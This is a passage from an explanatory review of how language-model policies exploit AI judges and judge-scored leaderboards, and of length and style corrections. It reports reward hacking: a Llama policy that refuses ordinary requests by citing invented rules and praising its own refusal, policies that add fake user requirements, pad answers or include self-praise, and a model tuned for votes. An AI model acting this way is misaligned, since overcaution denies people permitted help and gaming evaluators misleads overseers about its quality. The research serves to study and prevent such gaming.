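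Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy was refusing ordinary requests, citing a made-up rule against each one, and adding text that endorsed its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high grades, even though its instructions already told it to mark down answers designed to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but it still worked.

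It also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's other prompts, which are mostly difficult programming and mathematics questions.

Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult questions. It extended the user's request with requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on the benchmark, so training with a reasoning judge does not always produce a policy that cheats this effectively. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are also from the same company, OpenAI, and another company's model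 might not have been fooled.

The small judges probably learned gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that found a way to fool them could fool gpt-oss-120b too. Other judges learned to reason only by being rewarded for accurate grades, without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Training against them gave the more familiar result, in which the scores they assigned to the policy rose while the scores gpt-oss-120b assigned fell.

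### Similar accuracy, different policies

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 fixed examples. This agreement was a poor predictor of what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's grades for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
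| 4B, reasoning learned from rewards only | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from rewards only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge that agreed most with gpt-oss-120b was exploited by the policies in the usual way. Policies trained by the 4-billion-parameter judge with copied reasoning received far higher grades from gpt-oss-120b, although that judge had agreed less with gpt-oss-120b.

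*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two generative reward models that did about equally well on standard benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its average score on general, science, programming and instruction-following tests collapsed when the judge was the larger RRM-32B. The rewards rose steadily in both runs.

Reasoning before grading can make a judge worse for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, using as their gold standard a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories Reddit users voted for. It agreed with the votes on 79% of test pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some that reasoned first and some that only named the better story. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight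 matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that only named a winner reached a higher peak score under the gold standard. Its average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual scale.

A judge's accuracy was also an unreliable guide to when to stop training it. One reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the policy trained against the earlier version was better.

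This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the two studies used different gold standards. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it grades, while Raychev and colleagues used one that only names a winner. In both studies, policies scored best when their judge worked the same way as the gold standard and had learned directly from its output. Blind spots shared by the judge and the gold standard could therefore explain both results, a possibility Raychev and colleagues raise about their own. When they had a different Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by judges that only named a winner won 42, which is no clear advantage.

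The gold standard also allowed extreme repetition. In one of the runs with a judge that only named a winner, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the gold standard rated the policy highest.

### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy test relies on a fixed set of answers and usually counts all mistakes equally. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judges with similar overall scores differed substantially in how often they wrongly accepted or rejected a citation, so training against them would reinforce different behavior.

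Accuracy also omits how far apart a reward model's scores are, because it depends only on how the model ranks answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that learning depends on both. Suppose one judge scores four answers, from worst to best, 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03, and another scores them 2, 5, 4 and 9. The first ranks every pair correctly and the second gets one of the six pairs wrong, but the second's scores span a range more than 200 times as wide. A training method that uses the raw scores will learn very slowly from the first judge.

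Razin and colleagues call this spread reward variance, and measure it across the answers that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its former value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. (The inaccurate model can still help if it gives one very good answer a much higher score than everything else.)

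The variance of a judge's scores depends on what the policy writes, so the best judge for one policy may be a poor choice for another. A judge that separates terrible answers from decent ones, but scores all decent answers about the same, can improve a weak policy a lot but a strong one very little.

Razin and colleagues confirmed the main predictions in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on a reward model with high variance worked better than training on the true reward. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which should make low variance less of a problem, except when every score in a group is the same. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often a judge gives all the answers in a group the same reward.

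Low variance can't explain why policies exploited Liu and colleagues' judges, though. Those policies had no trouble raising their rewards, but they learned the wrong things.

Accuracy is more useful for choosing a judge to evaluate finished models. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 versions of AI judges that decided whether agents had completed tasks on a phone. Judges that scored higher on a standard accuracy measure also ranked the agents more like people did, with a correlation of 0.90. The agents in this comparison were not being trained against the judges. Better tests of judges may also help with training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test, built around individual users' preferences, predicted the results of best-of-n and PPO better than other benchmarks.

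### What stronger judges improve

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, on the same medical and science rubrics. They used a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the gold standard. On answers that the policy wrote before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of both.

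Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. This estimate is cautious because it requires all three to reject a criterion.

With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Under the weak judge, the share rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

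The gap between the judges was wider in training than the accuracy test suggested. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as the strong one. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, although the researchers counted them slightly differently in the test and in training.

The strong judge also produced a better policy on HealthBench, an outside measure. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked later and higher, and kept almost all of its improvement.

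Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a claim that was merely on the right topic. For example, if a criterion required both the dose of a drug and the reason for it, a judge might accept an answer that gave only the dose. A better judge made fewer of these mistakes, but the policy could still learn from the ones that remained.

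Judge size also mattered in Raychev and colleagues' experiments. Among judges that only named a winner, the 14-billion-parameter judge trained a 4-billion-parameter policy better than any smaller judge did. Size helped less consistently among reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

Developers who can't afford a panel of leading models may be able to detect the peak from the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score did not reveal the peak, because it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

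### What a rubric leaves out

A stronger judge can apply a rubric more accurately, but it can't make up for what the rubric omits. The medical policy trained with the strong judge won most comparisons when the three leading models judged with the rubric, but lost to the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

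The rubrics had encouraged this. Criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried only 8.6%. A rubric can easily list the facts that a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a bad one might add. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more incorrect claims.

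The judges that worked without the rubric were not entirely neutral. They were instructed to penalize padding and pay special attention to false claims, so they were bound to catch some of what the rubric had missed, though both instructions are reasonable for medical advice. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and things to avoid, verdicts with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% for the training rubrics. That fits the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training a policy on more balanced rubrics.

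Switching to a stronger judge, from GPT-4o-mini to gpt-oss-120b, still cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, though, the judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy's answers only 37.6% of the time.

Rubrics can also contain mistakes, especially when a language model writes them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to write scoring rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. The rubric gave credit for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug never works. An answer that made this claim scored 100, while an honest one scored 36.

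Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and write an answer to exploit it. The attack succeeded if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. It worked on 8% of 150 questions when Opus 5 had also written the rubrics, and on 26% when the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini had. Rubrics based on the benchmark's own lists of permitted and forbidden claims did not fail on any of 45 especially difficult questions, partly because those lists also determined which answers counted as dishonest.

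The exact rates are uncertain, since the measured success rate for one set of rubrics and attacks was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on how the researchers set up the model that checked for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues also did not train any policies. Their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy usually has to discover the rubric's flaws from the scores. Still, developers could look for these flaws before training starts, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing them then.

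### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the same judge and rubrics but leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. They do this because many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well-organized," which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by learning to open each answer with a neat bulleted summary. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable.

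Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change which answers the training favors on average, but it makes some rewards less dependable. Suppose two answers are each 4 points above their group's average. One gained all 4 points from a single criterion, and the other gained 1 point from each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first answer's lead is either 4 points or nothing, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. A trick that satisfies one criterion should therefore take longer to learn than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition, and their experiments don't establish that this is why the method works.

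GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 policies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold-standard scores. The test questions and rubrics came from outside the training data. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold-standard scores, both at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
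|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but quality still peaked and then fell. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better policy than training with dropout to step 600. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't check against a gold standard often enough to find the peak.

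The best setting varied among smaller policies, and one gained nothing in medicine from dropping half of the criteria. Dropping 60% made the 8-billion-parameter policy slightly worse than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most, but this lowered the late average in medicine to 27.0. Most of these results come from one training run per setting.

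Random dropping works less well when several criteria contain the same requirement in different words. If three criteria do and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together, which would remove the requirement half the time. This raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across six combinations of subject and policy size.

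Neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Dropout also can't remove a preference that affects the score whichever criteria remain, such as the bonus for self-praise that Wang and colleagues added to their judge's grades. If a judge favors long answers on every criterion, a policy will still score higher by writing them.

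## What high win rates on judge-scored leaderboards show

Developers often report a new model's progress as a win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new model's answers to another model's. A high win rate may come from better answers or from habits that judges favor, and readers can't tell which from the win rate alone.

### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compute a win rate

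AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot called Alpaca. The model being tested answers each one, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers serve as a fixed baseline. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers in random order and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself.

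Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Its researchers (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where people vote on anonymous chatbots' answers. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts on seven qualities, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge, and the researchers kept 500 from topics that rated highly.

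The Arena-Hard judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then rates on a five-point scale whether it prefers the tested model's answer or a baseline's. A heavy defeat therefore lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgments per model. The Bradley–Terry model converts these into a win rate against the baseline, which was originally a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Testing one model cost about $20.

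### AlpacaEval's length problem

AlpacaEval's creators knew that its judge favored longer answers but did not correct for this because human raters had shown a similar preference. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to exploit the judge's preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much they could gain. It compared models' ordinary answers with answers the models gave when asked either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates before and after correcting for length.

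| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 22.9% to 64.3%.

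The correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns log odds into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The model term measures how good the tested model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions suiting one of them better. The length term is

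φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

Here φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted chances of winning. This average estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

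Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline and φ is 0.6. It wins 61% of the time if its answers are one standard deviation longer, and 64% if they are two standard deviations longer. The corrected win rate is 50% in both cases.

The correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points when asked for detail, either because the detail was useful or because the correction did not remove all of the bias. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

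The leaderboard's order changed too. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. Open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most. One of them, a Mistral model from Snorkel that used DPO and best-of-16 sampling, fell eight places. Its answers were more than twice as long as those of the June 2023 GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

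Developers could exploit the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Limiting the size of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### Style control on Arena-Hard

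Li and colleagues added a similar correction to Arena-Hard, with extra terms for headers, bold type and lists. They tested it by giving Llama-3.1-70B different instructions about style:

| Instruction to the model | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the ordinary score by 9 points, and style control removed the whole gain. Asking for more formatting raised the ordinary score by only 0.4 points, but style control then put that version almost 7 points below the unmodified model. The scores don't show whether the heavy formatting made the answers worse in ways that the judge's preference for it had hidden, or whether style control subtracted more than the formatting had added.

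### Judge preferences and objective tests

A judge may reward more than length and formatting. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had Arena-Hard judges score a group of small models, mostly versions of Llama-3-8B with different post-training, on five qualities and on overall preference. The table gives the correlation between each quality's score and the overall score, averaged over four judges.

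| Quality | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures don't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that liked an answer for other reasons may have given it a high mark for style too. Feuer and colleagues therefore edited the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, although the instructions were to keep every factual claim. Rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

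GPT-4o-mini may have missed many of the false facts rather than detecting them and giving them little weight, and a stronger judge might catch more. But training a policy against this judge would discourage brevity far more than an occasional false statement.

Feuer and colleagues then assembled 19 existing tests with known answers, covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and measured how much each score changed after further training with DPO.

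| Starting model | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The losses in knowledge were small but mostly larger than the margin of error, while the changes in instruction following were within it. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. That conclusion may be too strong for safety, since the model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard also had the largest gain in safety. But the results do show that a model's win rate can more than double while its knowledge scores fall slightly.

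One likely reason is that GPT-4 had rated the answers in UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the DPO training, and a version of GPT-4 was also Arena-Hard's judge. The policies may have learned GPT-4's preferences in training and then scored well because the benchmark rewarded the same preferences. They may also have learned to write more clearly, which a knowledge test would not measure.

Feuer and colleagues also replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from nontechnical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Researchers have even obtained high win rates on benchmarks of this kind by giving the same contentless response to every question.

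### People reward style too

Chatbot Arena's rankings come from human votes, but its operators found that style affected those as well. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the correction they introduced, which adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference

Length, headers, bold type and lists each have their own γ and their own style difference. The style difference is (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the amounts of the feature in the two answers, and is then normalized. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33 before normalization) than between answers of 520 and 500 (0.02).

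Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three formatting features. If normalizing gives each difference a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the votes when the two models are equally strong. That would make the human voters of 2024 about as biased toward length as the imaginary judge of bread-dough answers.

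With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The estimated effect of each style feature depends on which other features the regression includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient γ for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

People also like a cheerful tone. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. Some of that preference may reflect other differences between the answers. Emoji had almost no effect in a regression that also included length, formatting and tone.

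The best-known case of a model tuned for human votes came the same month. Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison at first credited it to the released model, then corrected himself.

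LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then changed its rules and added the released version to its leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

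The experimental version also dropped in rank when LMArena controlled for style and tone. Its large lead over the released version shows how much tuning for votes can achieve, but we can't tell how much of the lead came from style, since Meta may have changed other things between the two versions.

A company can also improve its best score by entering more models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with more public models on Chatbot Arena tended to have higher top scores. Luck could explain part of this, because the highest score among ten equally good models would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. But successful companies also release more good models, which could produce the same pattern. Arena disputed several of the paper's claims.

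### Padding or useful content

Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons with answers twice as long as the baseline's, and its win rate falls to 50% under length control. The second half of each answer might repeat the first, or it might list a drug's side effects that the baseline left out. The lengths and verdicts are the same either way, so the regression lowers the win rate by the same amount.

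LMSYS acknowledges the difficulty with the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make a model's answer both longer and better. The regression estimates how the model would have done if its answers had been the same length as its rival's, but the model may only be able to shorten its answers by leaving out the steps.

A drop in a model's win rate after controlling for style is therefore weak evidence that the model exploits the judge's biases. The evidence is stronger if developers trained the model against a judge known to favor length and the model's answers grew longer during that training. Even then, the answers may have grown longer because they contained more information.

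A win rate that stays high under style control doesn't rule out exploitation either, because style control corrects only for the features it includes. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts by citing invented rules and refusing, which has little to do with bold type or lists. Exploitation may also leave the win rate almost unchanged, as it did for the self-praising policy in CHERRL.

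### Stronger signs of exploitation

The most direct test is to remove the suspected feature from the winning answers, as Zhang and colleagues did with formatting, and have both the judge and careful human raters compare the versions. If the judge prefers the original and people don't, the feature was raising the score without making the answer better. Feuer and colleagues ran half of this test with compressed answers, which the judge scored much lower, but they didn't have people rate them. In OpenAI's early work on summarization, people did compare shortened summaries with the originals, and they preferred the short versions more often than the reward model did.

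Another sign is a gain that disappears when people do the judging. The choice of people matters, because casual voters also reward length and cheerfulness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than being too short or having grammatical mistakes. Raters need time and sources to check the claims. If they agree with the AI judge after a quick look, they may share its bias.

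Objective tests avoid this problem, but they have to measure the same ability as the win rate. A model that writes better condolence letters may not know more chemistry, so a flat chemistry score wouldn't be evidence that its letters hadn't improved. Zhou's mathematics experiment meets this requirement. The judge accepted more answers, but no more answers were correct. For open-ended prompts, the closest equivalent is to check the individual claims in the winning answers.

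A gain may also depend on which model is the judge. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it judged itself, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged it, and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus did. But Mistral Large also gave the other three models an average of 7 points more than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only about 6 of the 13 extra points it gave itself look like a preference for its own answers. All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Li and colleagues found a similar mild effect on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced the effect.

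The same subtraction works for a trained policy. Developers can measure the policy's gain with a judge related to the one used in training and again with an unrelated judge, then subtract the difference that other models show between the two judges. A large remaining gap suggests that the policy has learned the preferences of the training judge's family. A small gap is less informative because judges from different companies can make the same mistakes, as they did in Zhou's experiment.

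Meta tuned the experimental Llama 4 model to win votes, and the model wrote in a style that wins them. This doesn't prove that its answers were worse than its rank implied. Proving that would require edited versions of those answers, or fact-checks of the ones that won.

### The leaderboards in late 2026

AlpacaEval's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and its judge both date from 2023. A leading 2026 model should beat that baseline so often that the benchmark can barely distinguish good models from better ones.

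The second version of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as its judges and style control as an option. Researchers still use Arena-Hard to evaluate policies trained against AI judges, as Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models almost daily through October 2026. Arena was still publishing a style-controlled text ranking in 2026. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user pointed out that the downloadable data lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May, and a maintainer added it. Arena stopped using style control by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently. Since September 2025, if Arena has tested a model anonymously,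 it has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in which it had inserted a comparison between two models. It found two new biases in these votes. People favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias but, as with length, could do so only after someone had noticed it.

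A newer leaderboard, Agent Arena, relies less on votes. Since June 2026, it has ranked models that carry out tasks, based partly on what users do next, such as downloading the resulting file, expressing disapproval or trying again. These measures can also be misleading. Until September, on the score for responding to corrections, a model earned nothing for getting things right the first time and had more chances to earn points if it made more mistakes. Another score used fixed rules to detect failed commands, and these rules sometimes counted successful commands as failures. In October, Arena replaced them with an AI judge.

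## Taking length and style out of the reward

Style control changes a model's place on a leaderboard without changing the model. Developers who want a policy that doesn't pad its answers have to change the reward it trains on. The available methods usually reduce a judge's preference for length, but it is much less certain that they produce better policies, because a policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may still raise it by exploiting another of the judge's biases.

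### Charging for length

The simplest correction is a fixed charge:

corrected score = score − λ × tokens / 100

A length penalty subtracts λ (lambda) points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens, and developers choose λ. The penalty works with any judge because it requires only the score and the length. In a GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, raising λ from 0 to 8 cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170.

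A length incentive can also work far too well, as the Indian company Gnani.AI found. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes training a policy for English and Indian languages against a generative reward model. The judge was given the policy's answers but not the reasoning that preceded them, so its scores did not directly control the reasoning's length, which began to drift.

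Raj and colleagues first gave a bonus to the answer with the shortest reasoning in each set. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved. One answer in a set always has the shortest reasoning, so this kind of bonus keeps rewarding shorter reasoning, however short it already is. They then set a target length and penalized reasoning that was longer or shorter. This shortened the reasoning by 60% but lowered the score by more than 25 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition where long reasoning is often necessary.

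The design they kept charges nothing up to a generous budget and penalizes only the excess:

penalty = 0 up to the budget, then rising with (length − budget)

This gives the policy no reason to shorten reasoning that is already within the budget. The same rule would work less well against a judge that favors long answers, because the policy could still raise its reward by padding every answer up to the limit.

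### Subtracting what length predicts

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) replaces the fixed charge with an estimate. Developers have the reward model score a large set of answers, and fit a smooth curve through the scores from the shortest answer to the longest. They then subtract the curve:

corrected score = score − typical score for an answer of that length

A long answer now has to beat other long answers to score well. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this with five reward models on AlpacaEval's prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

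But this correlation mixes answers to different prompts, while best-of-n and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt. Suppose a request to define a word gets answers of 50 and 100 words, which both score 4, and a request to explain a process gets answers of 250 and 300 words, which both score 6. Length makes no difference within either pair, but across all four answers the best-fitting line rises by 0.94 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line puts the 100-word definition 0.47 points below the 50-word one, so the correction introduces a bias toward short answers.

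Similarly, in the experiment, four of the five reward models favored shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original one had been. On school arithmetic problems, all five favored longer answers after the correction. When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores for best-of-n selection on AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate fell with two reward models and rose with two. With one reward model, accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

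Developers can avoid this mistake by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve. In the two-request example, the fitted line would then be flat, so the correction would change nothing.

### Changing how the reward model learns

Other methods try to keep the reward model from confusing length with quality in the first place. An early one was *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which gave a reward model two outputs. During its training, the two together had to predict which answer people preferred:

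training score = quality output + length output

A second objective trained the length output to correlate with the number of words and the quality output not to. The developers then discarded the length output and trained the policy on the quality output alone. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policies were better. One weakness is that the quality output has to leave out anything that makes good answers longer.

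Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, change the training pairs instead. Some pairs have answers with similar content but very different lengths, and others have answers with similar lengths but different content. Length doesn't help predict the preferred answer in the second type, so the reward model has to learn from the content. Their reward model favored long answers less, and the policy trained on it wrote more concise answers.

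*RRM* (2025), as Lamparth and colleagues describe it, creates extra pairs by borrowing answers written for other prompts and marking them as losers. A borrowed answer loses no matter how long or neatly formatted it is, which teaches the reward model that these features don't make an answer good. The method's guarantee depends on the assumption that the borrowed answer is always the worse one.

Developers can also overcorrect when balancing training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including several whose developers had selected the data to remove a preference for length. Some of these instead penalized correct answers for being wordy.

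### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that works in either case. A reward model first represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its final layer turns this list into a score. If the model represents length in a simple way, the hidden states of long answers should differ from those of short ones along one direction.

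To find the direction, they took correct solutions to school arithmetic problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model make them wordier, to an average of 477 words. They averaged the hidden states of the wordy solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Call this direction p. For any new answer with hidden state h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

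corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures how far h extends in that direction. If the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the effect on the score is

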